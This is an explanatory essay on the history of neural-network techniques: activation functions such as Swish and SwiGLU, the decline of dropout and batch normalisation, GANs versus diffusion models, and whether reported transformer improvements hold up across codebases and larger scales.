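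The search built each formula by applying simple functions such as x², sin x or σ(x) to the input and combining the results with an operation such as addition or taking the maximum. For small sets of formulas, the program tried every formula. For larger sets, of up to about 10^12 formulas, a second neural network proposed candidates and learned from their scores. Each score came from training a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10 for 10,000 steps.

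Ramachandran and colleagues then tried the best new functions in three larger networks. Only x · σ(βx), known as Swish, and max(x, σ(x)) matched or beat ReLU in all of them. Human ideas had shaped the search, since its list of operations for combining two inputs already included σ(x₁) · x₂, which becomes Swish when x₁ is βx and x₂ is x.

"Searching for Activation Functions" reports that Swish beat ReLU on all nine models in its main comparison, but by very different amounts. The gain in ImageNet accuracy was 2.2 percentage points on MobileNet, a small network for phones, and 0.1 on Inception-v4. Parametric ReLU did as well as Swish on MobileNet.

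Swish's success also weakened the usual explanation for ReLU's success, which was that a slope of 1 for positive inputs keeps the error signal from shrinking. Swish with β = 1 has a slope of only 0.5 at zero, and the slope stays below 1 until the input reaches about 1.25, so a long chain of Swish units should shrink the signal. Ramachandran and colleagues pointed to residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output and so let the signal bypass the activation function. A slope of exactly 1 is less valuable in networks that have these connections.

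### Gates without an explanation

Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, changed how the activation function fits into the network. In a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, each layer contains a feed-forward block. The ordinary version computes

f(xW₁)W₂

where x is the input, f the activation function and each W a matrix of weights. The gated version multiplies two branches together, element by element (⊗):

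(f(xW) ⊗ xV)W₂

A gated unit that applies an activation function f to one branch and multiplies the result by a second branch is called GeGLU if f is GELU and SwiGLU if f is SiLU. For example, if the first branch of a SwiGLU unit receives −1, SiLU turns it into about −0.27, and if the second branch gives 2, the output is about −0.27 × 2 = −0.54.

The extra matrix V would give the gated block an unfair advantage, so Shazeer cut its hidden layer from 3,072 units to 2,048. Both versions then had about 4.7 million weights. He trained the models to fill in missing stretches of text and measured the loss on new text:

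| Function f | Loss, ordinary block | Loss, gated block |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.677 | 1.645 |
| GELU | 1.679 | 1.633 |
| SiLU | 1.683 | 1.636 |
| Sigmoid | not tested | 1.663 |
| None | not tested | 1.648 |

In the ordinary block, GELU and SiLU were no better than ReLU. Gating helped all three. Most surprisingly, a gated block with no activation function (last row) beat every ordinary block. This block is still nonlinear because it multiplies two functions of the input. Most of the improvement therefore came from the multiplication rather than the choice of f. Each figure comes from one full-length run, and shorter repeated runs varied by 0.003 to 0.010, so the gap between GeGLU and SwiGLU is too small to show that either is better.

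Shazeer offered no theory and attributed the results to "divine benevolence". Gates were familiar from LSTM, but nobody had derived from theory that they would help here. Six years later, *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still calls the reasons gates help poorly understood, and proposes an explanation based on how much faster training moves in some directions than in others.

Another recent result suggests that the exact shape of the gate may hardly matter. Ge, Yang and Nie (2026), in *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?*, built a gate that, unlike SiLU, stops growing for large positive inputs. Models with this gate had a loss within about 0.1% of SwiGLU's at 9 and 30 million parameters. Suppressing large gate values in an already trained SwiGLU model did affect it, so networks seem to adapt to whatever function they train with. These models are tiny, though, and small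 differences can grow with scale.

### What recent language models use

According to *Prox* (2026), SwiGLU was still the most widely adopted gated form in July 2026, used in models such as Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral. Google's open Gemma models use GeGLU (*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*, 2026). NVIDIA's Nemotron-3 is an exception and uses squared ReLU.

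SwiGLU has a weakness that small experiments did not make obvious. For large positive inputs, SiLU(x) is almost equal to x, so when both branches are large, their product grows like x². *PowLU* (2026) attributes extreme activation values in large training runs to this growth. Some developers clip SwiGLU's values, while PowLU replaces SwiGLU with a function that grows more slowly. PowLU was competitive with both ordinary and clipped SwiGLU in models of 7.9 billion and 124 billion parameters.

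### Why ReLU keeps coming back

ReLU's exact zeros give it one practical advantage over its smooth successors. When a unit outputs zero, a computer can skip the weights that would multiply that output. GELU's output for an input of −5 is about a millionth below zero, which is useless to the network but still has to be multiplied.

*ReLU Strikes Back* (2023) found that three language models reached the same accuracy with ReLU, GELU or SiLU after fine-tuning, and that skipping the zeros ReLU produces could cut the arithmetic needed to run a model by up to a factor of three. Doing less arithmetic does not always save time, because GPUs are built for regular blocks of numbers and often handle scattered zeros slowly.

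Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, wrote new GPU code to deal with this. They put ReLU into the gated block and added a small penalty on the size of the activations, which made over 99% of them zero with little effect on performance. The model ran up to 20.5% faster and trained up to 21.9% faster. These gains are useful but small for a method that removes 99% of the activations in the part of the network that uses the most compute.

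Squared ReLU came from another automated search, described in *Primer* (2021). Squaring ReLU's output was one of the two changes that helped most reliably in follow-up tests. In *To 2:4 Sparsity and Beyond* (2026), more than 90% of squared ReLU's outputs were zero in models trained with it from the start.

The benefit of squared activation functions depends on how and where developers use them. *Model Casting and Low-Parameter Gating* (2026) switched finished models to new functions and trained them further. Only 40% of squared ReLU's outputs were then zero, against more than 70% for plain ReLU. The two functions are zero for the same inputs, so the difference must come from how the weights adapted. In *Bug or Feature²* (2026), squared functions helped a small language model but lowered a vision transformer's accuracy by 7 to 10 points.

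### One large change and many small ones

The move away from saturating functions addressed a more serious problem than the replacements that came after ReLU. Glorot and Bengio's sigmoid networks with five hidden layers had done little better than guessing on one task. By contrast, when Ramachandran and colleagues tested nine variants on Inception-v4, the best reached 79.6% accuracy and the worst 78.3%.

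Theory was a fairly good guide to the large change, from sigmoid to ReLU. Hochreiter's analysis of vanishing gradients had identified the sigmoid's small slopes as a problem long before ReLU became standard. Theory was a poor guide to the smaller changes that followed. SELU had the most rigorous theory but survives only in niches, and ELU had a careful argument about mean activations. GELU, supported by a loose analogy with dropout, and SwiGLU, with no theoretical argument, were adopted more widely. These are only a few cases, chosen with hindsight, and theory can produce lasting techniques, as the starting weights derived by He and colleagues show. But a gain of 1% depends on the normalisation, residual connections and hardware around the function, which a theory of the function alone leaves out.

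Researchers found Swish, squared ReLU and SwiGLU through search and trial, perhaps because these methods test a function inside a real network. Researchers still use both methods. *Mining Generalizable Activation Functions* (2026) used AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models write and improve programs, to invent functions such as GELUSine, starting from plain ReLU. *Partial Gating Improves Language Modeling in MoE Transformers* (November 2026) reported that a modified gate lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 0.30% to 1.65% compared with SwiGLU. The gain appeared in all 11 configurations of one experiment, the largest with about a billion parameters. In another experiment, the smallest model did slightly worse with the modified gate.

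## Why did dropout, batch normalisation and GANs lose their place?

In the late 2010s, dropout and batch normalisation were standard parts of deep networks, and generative adversarial networks (GANs) produced the best artificial images. Large language models now typically use neither dropout nor batch normalisation, and most image generation relies on diffusion models. Dropout became unnecessary when researchers stopped training language models repeatedly on the same data. Batch normalisation was replaced by methods that suited transformers better. With GANs, however, researchers moved to diffusion models before anyone had properly compared the two on very large datasets.

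### Dropout and data that never repeat

Dropout is a regulariser that removes a random share of a layer's activations at every training step. In its usual modern form, it replaces each activation h with

h′ = m · h / (1 − p)

where p is the dropout rate, and m is 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise. Dividing by 1 − p keeps the average of h′ equal to h, so the network can run without dropout once training ends. At a rate of 0.5, an activation of 0.8 becomes 0 half of the time and 1.6 the other half.

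Hinton's group introduced dropout in 2012, removing units at random at each training step with a probability of 0.5. They argued that units in a large network co-adapt, so that a unit becomes useful only in combination with particular other units. These combinations often fit chance patterns in the training data. If the other units can be removed, each unit has to learn a feature that is useful without them.

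AlexNet used dropout in the same year, and a fuller paper by Nitish Srivastava and colleagues followed in 2014. Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, recall that researchers saw dropout as a breakthrough that reduced overfitting in almost every application, and that it stayed standard for about a decade. The size of the benefit varied. In Paine and colleagues' tests with few labelled images, dropout alone helped much less than shifting and mirroring the images did.

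A network overfits mainly when it trains repeatedly on the same examples. Image classifiers of the 2010s often went through ImageNet about 100 times, but a large language model usually makes a single pass, or epoch, through its training text. Almost every batch is new, so dropout has little overfitting to prevent but still adds noise to every step. For the same reason, penalties on large weights had not helped Erhan and colleagues' networks when they trained on an endless supply of digits.

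*One Epoch Is All You Need* (2019) proposed a dropout rate that starts at zero in the first epoch and rises in later ones. Developers lowered dropout towards zero more gradually. The original transformer used rates as high as 0.3. BERT, GPT-2 and T5 used 0.1, and LLaMA's developers reported no dropout.

Liu and colleagues could find no thorough test of this change, so they ran one. They trained a BERT model on 10 billion tokens of web text, and two Pythia models, with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters, on the Pile, a mixed collection of text. They compared dropout rates of 0, 0.1 and 0.3. Models trained without dropout predicted new text better. The Pythia models trained without it also did better on BLiMP, which covers 67 grammatical phenomena and tests whether a model gives a higher probability to the correct sentence in each pair. After fine-tuning, the BERT model trained without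 dropout was better at answering questions, but only marginally better at judging whether one sentence follows from another. In the larger Pythia model, a rate of 0.15 did less harm than 0.3 but still slowed learning.

Liu and colleagues also tested a 2023 proposal to use dropout only early in training, but using it for the first 35% of training still gave worse models than leaving it out. Dropout also made facts stored in BERT harder to change with one editing method, though it made no significant difference with another. Liu and colleagues suspected that dropout leads a network to store several independent copies of the same fact.

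The largest of these models is small by current standards. The results support leaving out dropout, but developers of large models had stopped using it years earlier.

Dropout may still be useful when data repeat. Liu and colleagues left it on while fine-tuning BERT to answer questions, because they went over those examples twice. *No Train No Gain* (2023) reports that layer dropping, a related method that skips whole layers, prevented overfitting over several epochs but brought no benefit in single-epoch training. If developers run short of new text and have to reuse what they have, they will have a good reason to try dropout again.

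### The wrong explanation for batch normalisation

Batch normalisation, which Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced in 2015, puts each unit's values on a common scale:

y = γ · (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the unit's values over the current batch of examples, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The network learns γ and β, which can give the values a different scale and mean if that helps. Suppose a unit outputs 2, 4, 6 and 8 for a batch of four images. The mean and the variance are both 5, so the normalised values before γ and β are applied are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34.

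Ioffe and Szegedy attributed the benefit of batch normalisation to a reduction in what they called internal covariate shift. Every update to one layer changes the inputs to the layers above it, so those layers have to keep adjusting. Batch normalisation holds the mean and variance of these inputs steady, which should make learning easier.

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, tested whether batch normalisation helps by stabilising layer inputs. They trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 without batch normalisation, with it, and with it followed by random noise. The noise's mean and variance changed at every step, which made layer inputs less stable than in the network without batch normalisation. The noisy network still trained almost as well as the one with ordinary batch normalisation, and much better than the one without.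 When they added the same amount of noise to the network without batch normalisation, it did not learn at all.

They then tried a broader definition of internal covariate shift. They computed the gradient G for one layer, updated all the layers below it, and computed the gradient again as G′. The distance ‖G − G′‖ measures how much the layer's task has changed. By this measure, networks with batch normalisation had as much shift as networks without it, or more. In a 25-layer network with no activation functions, G and G′ were almost identical without batch normalisation and nearly uncorrelated with it, yet the normalised network trained far better.

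Santurkar and colleagues proposed that batch normalisation works by making the loss smoother, so that the gradient remains a reliable guide over a longer step and training can use a higher learning rate. Early in training, the gradient changed almost 100 times less along a step when the network had batch normalisation. They also proved a bound for adding one normalised layer to an otherwise identical network:

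‖ĝ‖² ≤ (γ²/σ²) · [‖g‖² − (Σgᵢ)²/m − (Σgᵢŷᵢ)²/m]

Here, g is the gradient with respect to a unit's outputs without normalisation, ĝ is the same gradient with normalisation, ŷ is the normalised output, and m is the number of examples in the batch. The two subtracted terms are the parts of the gradient that would only shift or rescale all the outputs together, which normalisation would undo. The bound does not guarantee a smaller gradient, because γ could be larger than σ, though σ tended to be large in practice.

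The evidence against the old explanation is stronger than the evidence for the new one. The noise experiment removed the supposed cause and the benefit remained, whereas Santurkar and colleagues mostly observed that smoothness and faster training occurred together. They did find that three other ways of normalising also smoothed the loss and worked about as well, even though they made the layer inputs less stable.

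Batch normalisation was still worth using, because it raised accuracy from 80% to 83% in their basic setup. As with unsupervised pretraining, it stayed in use after its original explanation, internal covariate shift, came into doubt. A forecaster who had expected that doubt to end its use would have been wrong.

Lipton and Steinhardt's *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* uses batch normalisation as an example of speculation that reads like established fact. Lipton and Steinhardt point out that Ioffe and Szegedy never specified how to measure the change in a layer's inputs, which makes the claim hard to test. Another group was already calling the problem "well known" in 2015. Lipton and Steinhardt contrast this with Srivastava and colleagues' 2014 dropout paper, which compares dropout to sexual reproduction at length but keeps the comparison in a section labelled "Motivation".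 They also give examples of the same fault from Steinhardt's own papers.

### From batches to single tokens

Batch normalisation declined because its output for one example depends on which other examples are in the batch. This had already caused trouble with the small batches used for object detectors. Collecting the averages it needs also takes time and communication between processors. Layer normalisation avoids the dependence on the batch by averaging over the features of a single token. RMS normalisation, or RMSNorm, simplifies this by leaving out the mean.

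| Method | What it averages over | Subtracts the mean? | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation | One feature, across the batch | Yes | Convolutional networks |
| Layer normalisation | One token, across its features | Yes | Transformers |
| RMSNorm | One token, across its features | No | Recent language models |

For a token with features 1, 2 and 6, layer normalisation gives −0.93, −0.46 and 1.39. RMSNorm divides each feature by the square root of the average squared value, about 3.70, and gives 0.27, 0.54 and 1.62.

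Layer normalisation works well in transformers because the scale of the activations varies a lot from token to token. *Transformers without Normalization* (Zhu, Chen et al., 2025) lists LLaMA, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek among the models that use RMSNorm, a version of layer normalisation that doesn't subtract the mean. Leaving out this step seems to make little difference to accuracy. *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?* (2026) reports a loss of 3.631 for layer normalisation and 3.635 for RMSNorm in models with 64 million parameters.

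Convolutional networks can still use batch normalisation, so its popularity depended partly on theirs. A careful study of normalisation in 2016 could have shown that batch normalisation works poorly with small batches, but not that transformers would become the dominant architecture.

### Doing without normalisation

Researchers generally assumed that deep networks needed some form of normalisation. Zhu and colleagues challenged this after plotting layer normalisation's outputs against its inputs in trained transformers. In the deeper layers, the plots looked like tanh curves. About 99% of the points lay on the nearly straight middle of the curve, and the rest were extreme values that normalisation had squashed.

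They therefore replaced each normalisation layer with a function they called Dynamic Tanh (DyT):

DyT(x) = γ · tanh(αx) + β

where α is a single learned number for each layer. DyT doesn't compute any averages. During training, α stayed close to 1 divided by the standard deviation of the inputs, so the network learned part of what normalisation would have calculated.

DyT raised the ImageNet accuracy of a standard vision transformer from 82.3% to 82.5%. In LLaMA models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, training loss with DyT was within 0.01 of RMSNorm's, and the average score on 15 tests was the same. Processing time for the 7-billion-parameter model fell by about 8%. But the language models needed an extra learned scale at the input and careful tuning of α's starting value, which had to be smaller in wider networks. Replacing batch normalisation with DyT in ResNet-50, a convolutional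 network, reduced accuracy from 76.2% to 68.9%.

So tanh had largely disappeared from hidden layers because it saturates, but it returned in a role where squashing large values is useful. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers*, searched for better functions of this kind and found that good ones were bounded, centred near zero, sensitive to small inputs, and always rising or always falling. The best they found was Derf, based on the S-shaped error function erf(αx + s), where s is another learned number. It beat layer normalisation on images, speech and DNA, and matched it on a small language model.

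Models with Derf or DyT fitted their training data slightly worse than normalised ones, even where they did better on new data. Chen and colleagues concluded that these functions act partly as regularisers. If so, their advantage should disappear with enough training data, and *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?* provides some evidence of this. DyT cut the loss on new text from 9.384 to 6.819 with one million training tokens, but raised it from 3.631 to 4.313 with 118 million.

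The choice of optimiser matters too. *Does Your Optimizer Care How You Normalize?* (2026) reports that DyT's loss was 0.22 higher than RMSNorm's at one billion parameters when training used Muon, a newer optimiser. Saturation, an old problem with tanh, was also more common under Muon. In one layer, 27% of DyT's values were saturated under Muon, compared with 12% under AdamW, a more established optimiser. For Derf, the figures were 79% and 9%. *Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent* (2026) makes the related objection that nothing in DyT's design guarantees stable training at scale.

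Zhu and colleagues showed that normalisation isn't strictly necessary, even in a model with 70 billion parameters. But an 8% saving is a weak reason to replace a reliable method with one that needs more tuning and may work poorly with some optimisers.

### Two networks in competition

Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced GANs in 2014. A GAN has a generator G, which turns random numbers z into an image, and a discriminator D, which estimates the probability that an image is real. Both train on the same quantity:

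average of log D(x) over real images x + average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over generated images

Updates to the discriminator raise this quantity and updates to the generator lower it. If the discriminator assigns every real image a 0.9 probability of being real and every generated image 0.2, the quantity is about −0.33. If it can't tell them apart and assigns every image 0.5, the quantity is −1.39.

A GAN's generator and discriminator keep changing each other's task, so training may oscillate or diverge. The generator may also suffer mode collapse, producing only a few kinds of image. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) attributes mode collapse to the discriminator's use of a single boundary between real and generated images. The generator can succeed by moving all its images just across that boundary, without covering the variety of the real ones.

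A diffusion model has only one network and a fixed task. Training adds random noise ε to a real image x₀ to make a noisy image xₜ, where t sets the amount of noise. The network ε_θ learns to predict the noise by minimising

‖ε_θ(xₜ, t) − ε‖²

To make a new image, a diffusion model starts from pure noise and removes a little of it at a time. This takes tens or hundreds of passes through the network, whereas a GAN needs one.

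In *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, Dhariwal and Nichol (2021) set out to outperform the best GAN on ImageNet, a 2018 design called BigGAN-deep. They measured image quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares generated and real images using the features of a trained classifier. A lower FID is better.

Dhariwal and Nichol suspected that GANs were ahead because researchers had spent longer refining their architectures, and because GANs sacrifice some variety for quality. They gave diffusion models both advantages. They changed the architecture, which cut the FID from 13.21 to 10.21 in one series of tests. They then used a classifier's gradient to steer each step towards the desired category, which improved quality but reduced variety. The finished models set records, with an FID of 2.97 for images 128 pixels wide and 4.59 for those 256 pixels wide, and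 could match BigGAN-deep with as few as 25 passes.

This was good evidence that a carefully tuned diffusion model could beat the best existing GAN, but weaker evidence that diffusion was the better method, because nobody had put the same work into a new GAN. According to Huang and colleagues, the widely used StyleGAN networks still resembled a design from 2015 once their special tricks were removed.

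### Beaten or deserted?

In *GANs Didn't Fail, They Were Abandoned* (2022), Gwern Branwen argued that researchers gave up on GANs through historical accident and fashion. Gwern found little evidence for the usual reasons given, that GANs are unstable and don't scale. There were few comparisons at equal quality and computation, and no published study of how GANs improve with scale. The papers cited for instability were mostly years old and used small datasets.

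The best evidence for Gwern's view is an unreleased version of BigGAN that its designers trained on JFT-300M, a dataset about 300 times as large as the usual ImageNet. Andrew Brock, who worked on BigGAN, saw no divergence in that training, even though the model was larger and he had not retuned it. Brock told Gwern that he moved on because his interests had changed, not because BigGAN had problems. In 2020 Gwern and other members of the volunteer group Tensorfork also trained GANs on a mixture of about 110 million images, and training stayed stable.

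However, a GAN can train stably and still produce poor images. Tensorfork's StyleGAN 2 produced mostly "suggestive blobs", and its BigGAN had a bug and was far from finished. Gwern also asked other researchers for examples of large GANs that had failed and received none, but people rarely publish failed runs. The reasons for deep networks' poor reputation before 2006 were also mostly unpublished.

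One can also reasonably argue that diffusion deserved to win. *Improved Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Nichol and Dhariwal, 2021) found that image quality improved smoothly with model size and computation, so a developer can predict how much increasing either will help. Dhariwal and Nichol's later paper described GANs as prone to collapse without carefully chosen settings. Even Goodfellow, in Le Random's *Ian Goodfellow on Inventing GANs*, largely attributes their decline to the added difficulty of training a second network inside the training of the first.

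Later comparisons suggest that GANs still had room to improve. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Image Synthesis with GANs* (2023) found that StyleGAN-XL, with 166 million parameters, produced results comparable to those of DiT, a diffusion model with 675 million.

Huang and colleagues then gave GANs the kind of overhaul that diffusion models had received. Their network, R3GAN, has a discriminator that compares each generated image with a real one. If s is the discriminator's score and σ the sigmoid, the quantity to train on becomes

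average of log σ(s(x) − s(G(z)))

They added penalties on how steeply the score changes around real and generated images, and proved that training converges if it starts close enough to the solution. In a test with 1,000 kinds of image, a model trained with the new loss and both penalties produced all of them, while one trained with the classic loss and the same penalties produced 693. With the penalty on real images alone, training diverged under either loss.

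Huang and colleagues also rebuilt StyleGAN2 in stages. On a dataset of faces, removing its special features raised the FID from 7.52 to 12.46. The new loss lowered it to 11.65, and a modern architecture lowered it further to 7.05. Most of the direct improvement came from the architecture, though they argue that the new loss's stability made those changes possible. Among techniques popular in other fields, they report that batch normalisation often cripples GAN training and that GELU and Swish gave worse images than leaky ReLU.

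Their results for ImageNet images 64 pixels wide put R3GAN ahead of several well-known diffusion models:

| Model | Year | Type | Passes per image | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN-deep | 2018 | GAN | 1 | 4.06 |
| ADM (Dhariwal and Nichol) | 2021 | Diffusion | 250 | 2.91 |
| EDM | 2022 | Diffusion | 79 | 2.23 |
| R3GAN | 2025 | GAN | 1 | 2.09 |

This comparison has the opposite bias from the one in 2021 because it compares a new GAN with older diffusion models. R3GAN's images were also slightly less varied than those of many diffusion models, and Huang and colleagues had not tested it on larger ImageNet images or text-to-image generation. R3GAN makes it hard to argue that GANs are inherently too unstable to train, but it doesn't show whether they would have kept up with diffusion models trained on billions of captioned images.

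Both sides are probably partly right. GANs seem to have been workable at scale for people who knew how to train them, but diffusion models required less of that skill, so developers planning expensive training runs had good reason to choose them. They didn't need proof that GANs would fail, and after they switched, few people were interested in finding out whether GANs would.

Some diffusion models, which succeeded GANs, still use the GAN's adversarial loss, in which a discriminator judges the images. Diffusion models are slow because they need many passes, and developers can reduce the number by fine-tuning a trained model with this loss. Hybrids can also use it from the start of training. In Huang and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10, the hybrid DDGAN reached an FID of 3.75 with four passes, while DDPM, an early diffusion model, needed 1,000 passes to reach 3.21.

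## Do reported improvements hold up in other hands and at larger scale?

Researchers who propose a new technique usually test it in their own code and on models of one or two sizes. The ELU activation function lowered error rates in its inventors' networks but raised them in some networks that other people tried. Anyone who forecasts from published gains therefore needs to know how often an improvement transfers, meaning that it reappears in another codebase, on another task or in a larger model.

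### Forty changes to the transformer

By 2021 researchers had proposed dozens of changes to the transformer, but the most widely used models had adopted few of them. To find out why, Sharan Narang and colleagues at Google built more than 40 of the changes into one codebase and trained every version in the same way. Their paper was called *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*

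The unmodified model had 223 million parameters, and nearly all the variants matched it in either parameter count or amount of computation. Narang and colleagues trained each model to fill in missing stretches of web text, using about 34 billion tokens, then fine-tuned it to answer questions, summarise articles and solve a set of language problems called SuperGLUE. They also trained each variant separately to translate English into German.

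Most of the changes brought no meaningful improvement, and many made the model worse. The table shows a selection.

| Variant | Parameters | Final loss | SuperGLUE score | Training steps per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified, with ReLU | 223 million | 1.838 | 71.7 | 3.50 |
| SwiGLU | 223 million | 1.789 | 76.0 | 3.53 |
| RMSNorm | 223 million | 1.821 | 75.5 | 3.68 |
| Mixture of softmaxes | 232 million | 1.821 | 76.8 | 2.24 |
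| Switch Transformer | 1,100 million | 1.758 | 75.4 | 3.18 |
| SELU | 223 million | 1.948 | 68.8 | 3.55 |
| Dynamic convolution | 257 million | 2.047 | 58.3 | 2.65 |
| Universal Transformer | 84 million | 2.053 | 70.1 | 0.88 |

The Switch Transformer, a mixture of experts, replaces a feed-forward block with many alternatives, called experts, and sends each token to only one of them. It has five times as many parameters as the unmodified model but does about the same amount of arithmetic, because each token uses only one expert. A mixture of softmaxes combines several sets of output probabilities, and the Universal Transformer applies the same layer repeatedly.

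The changes that helped were mostly small, such as a new activation function, or added parameters or slowed the model down. Researchers had developed several of these, including the Switch Transformer, in the same codebase that Narang and colleagues used. This suggests that a gain can depend on code details that papers leave out. Shazeer, who proposed SwiGLU, had also led the work on that codebase and co-authored the study, so it wasn't a fully independent test of SwiGLU.

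Faulty reimplementations could also explain the failures. Narang and colleagues wrote to the inventors of 12 techniques, and the six who replied all confirmed that the code was correct. Nobody outside the team seems to have checked the other implementations.

Some gains were real but limited to one task. Transparent attention, which adds connections across the layers that read the input, raised the translation score slightly, from 26.62 to 26.80, but scored only 54.3 on SuperGLUE, a language-understanding benchmark. Its inventors designed it for translation, so they could have accurately reported an improvement that does not appear on other tasks.

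The study was a fairly good guide to what developers would adopt. SwiGLU and RMSNorm improved the model without slowing it down, and both are now standard in language models. The mixture of softmaxes made training almost 40% slower and has not become standard.

### How large does a gain have to be?

Five years later, in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (2026), Zhao, Lu and colleagues at Tencent repeated the exercise with newer modifications and larger models. They started from a standard model that already included SwiGLU and RMSNorm. They trained versions with 1.2 billion parameters on 23 billion tokens each and measured average accuracy on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and reading. They refer to 20 modifications, but their results table lists 19 and the unmodified baseline.

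Two training runs of the same model give slightly different scores, because the starting weights and the order of the data are random. Zhao and colleagues measured this noise floor by training the baseline three times. It scored 48.20%, 48.15% and 48.53%, which gives a mean of 48.29% and a standard deviation of 0.208 percentage points. They then expressed each result as a multiple of that standard deviation:

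z = (score − 48.29) / 0.208

A change called Softpick scored 49.22%, so its z is about 4.5. If the noise follows a bell curve, a change that does nothing will have a z above 2 or below −2 about 5% of the time. With 2 and −2 as the cutoffs, six of the changes improved the model, six made it worse, and seven made no detectable difference.

If all 19 changes were useless, though, the chance that at least one would pass a 5% test is 1 − 0.95^19, or 62%. To account for this, the Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each change has to pass a 0.26% test, which requires a z of about 3. Only two of the six gains remained significant after the correction, compared with five of the six losses.

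Both surviving gains came from small changes to the inside of a layer. In a transformer's attention mechanism, each token takes a weighted average of information from the tokens before it. A function called softmax turns a score sⱼ for each of those tokens into a weight:

weightⱼ = e^(sⱼ) / Σ e^(s)

Zhao and colleagues' version of Softpick subtracts 1/n from each attention weight, where n is the number of tokens, then applies ReLU, which sets negative results to zero. With four tokens, weights of 0.60, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02 become 0.35, 0.05, 0 and 0, so the model ignores tokens with below-average weights. The other surviving technique, HybridNorm, normalises the signal before attention but after the feed-forward block.

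Zhao and colleagues then trained some of the models again with 3 billion parameters.

| Change | Gain at 1.2 billion (points) | z | Gain at 3 billion (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softpick | +0.93 | 4.5 | +0.95 |
| HybridNorm | +0.67 | 3.2 | Training failed |
| QK-Norm | +0.53 | 2.5 | +1.39 |
| Sandwich Norm | +0.51 | 2.5 | +0.99 |
| Squared ReLU | +0.49 | 2.4 | +0.93 |
| Selective attention | +0.45 | 2.2 | +1.07 |
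| Selective attention with QK-Norm | +0.23 | 1.1 | +1.18 |
| QK-Norm with GeGLU | +0.34 | 1.6 | +1.69 |
| Sigmoid attention | −16.1 | −77.7 | −18.0 |

HybridNorm, one of the two best-supported gains, failed when the model was made wider and deepened from 24 layers to 28. It failed with all three random seeds, each time within the first 3,500 of 44,000 steps. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to a known weakness of normalising after a block, which lets the variance of the activations grow with depth.

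The other results at 3 billion parameters were more encouraging than the paper's title suggests. All seven promising changes that finished training beat the baseline, although six of them had not been significant after the Bonferroni correction at 1.2 billion. The largest gain came from combining GeGLU with QK-Norm, which normalises the vectors that produce the attention scores. That combination had been indistinguishable from noise at the smaller size. The correction reduces false alarms, but it also rejects real gains too small to stand out from the noise in a single run.

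Zhao and colleagues trained the larger baseline only once, so an unlucky run would make all seven changes look better than they are. The baseline would have to be about 1.7 points too low to explain every gain, which is roughly eight times the standard deviation measured at 1.2 billion. Some of the gains are probably real, but their order means little, since Softpick fell from first place at the smaller size to sixth of the seven at the larger one.

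The noise floor is also uncertain because it was estimated from only three runs. The true standard deviation could easily be half the estimate or several times larger. Zhao and colleagues also trained Softpick three times. In a test that allows for this uncertainty, the probability of so large a difference arising by chance is 0.5%. Multiplied by 19, that becomes about 10%, so even Softpick would fail the correction. They argue that a test of a single method needs no correction, but they had chosen Softpick for extra runs because it was the strongest change of its type.

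The choice of measurement matters as much as the statistics. Sigmoid attention replaces softmax with a separate sigmoid for each token, so the weights no longer have to add up to 1. Its loss on new text was only 2.4% above the baseline's, but its accuracy on the 12 tests was 16 points lower. In the 2021 study, loss had predicted SuperGLUE scores fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.87. Zhao and colleagues found the mismatch between loss and accuracy mainly in changes to how attention computes its output, and many of the newer ideas are changes of this kind.

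### Did the new techniques get a fair chance?

Both studies trained every model with the same settings, which researchers had spent years tuning for the ordinary transformer. A change that needs a different learning rate or different starting weights would therefore look worse than it is.

Narang and colleagues replied that a useful improvement should work without much retuning. They added that if settings were the main problem, a few of the 40 changes should have happened to suit the shared settings. They also tried tuning the Universal Transformer, whose loss after a short training run was initially 2.40, compared with 2.182 for the unmodified model. Of the 25 configurations they tried, only two did better than the first attempt, and the best reached 2.265.

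This result supports both sides. Tuning closed about 60% of the gap, a larger improvement than SwiGLU gave in the main comparison. But the Universal Transformer still performed worse, and the settings that worked reduced the number of times it repeated its layer from 16 to two, which removed much of what made it different from an ordinary transformer.

The history of pretraining is a reason to take the objection seriously. Plain deep networks lost the early comparisons with pretrained ones largely because their starting weights were unsuitable. HybridNorm might likewise train at 3 billion parameters with other settings. HyperConnections also failed, but Zhao and colleagues' version left out part of the original design because their shared code could not accommodate it.

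Tuning every technique separately creates the opposite problem, since inventors usually have more reason to tune their own method than the baseline. The fairest solution would be to give each method, including the baseline, the same tuning budget, but that takes a lot of computation. Narang and colleagues would have needed 1,000 training runs to try 25 configurations for each of 40 changes.

Tests with shared settings measure only whether a technique works when a developer adds it to an existing model without retuning. The results are a poor measure of what the technique could achieve, but they may predict adoption well, since ease of tuning probably also helped diffusion models displace GANs.

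### When the gain depends on scale

Even a careful comparison can favour the wrong technique if it uses models of the wrong size. To compare techniques across sizes, researchers use the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a technique cuts the computation needed to reach a given performance. If the old technique needs 3 × 10^20 arithmetic operations to reach that performance and the new one needs 10^20, the gain is 3.

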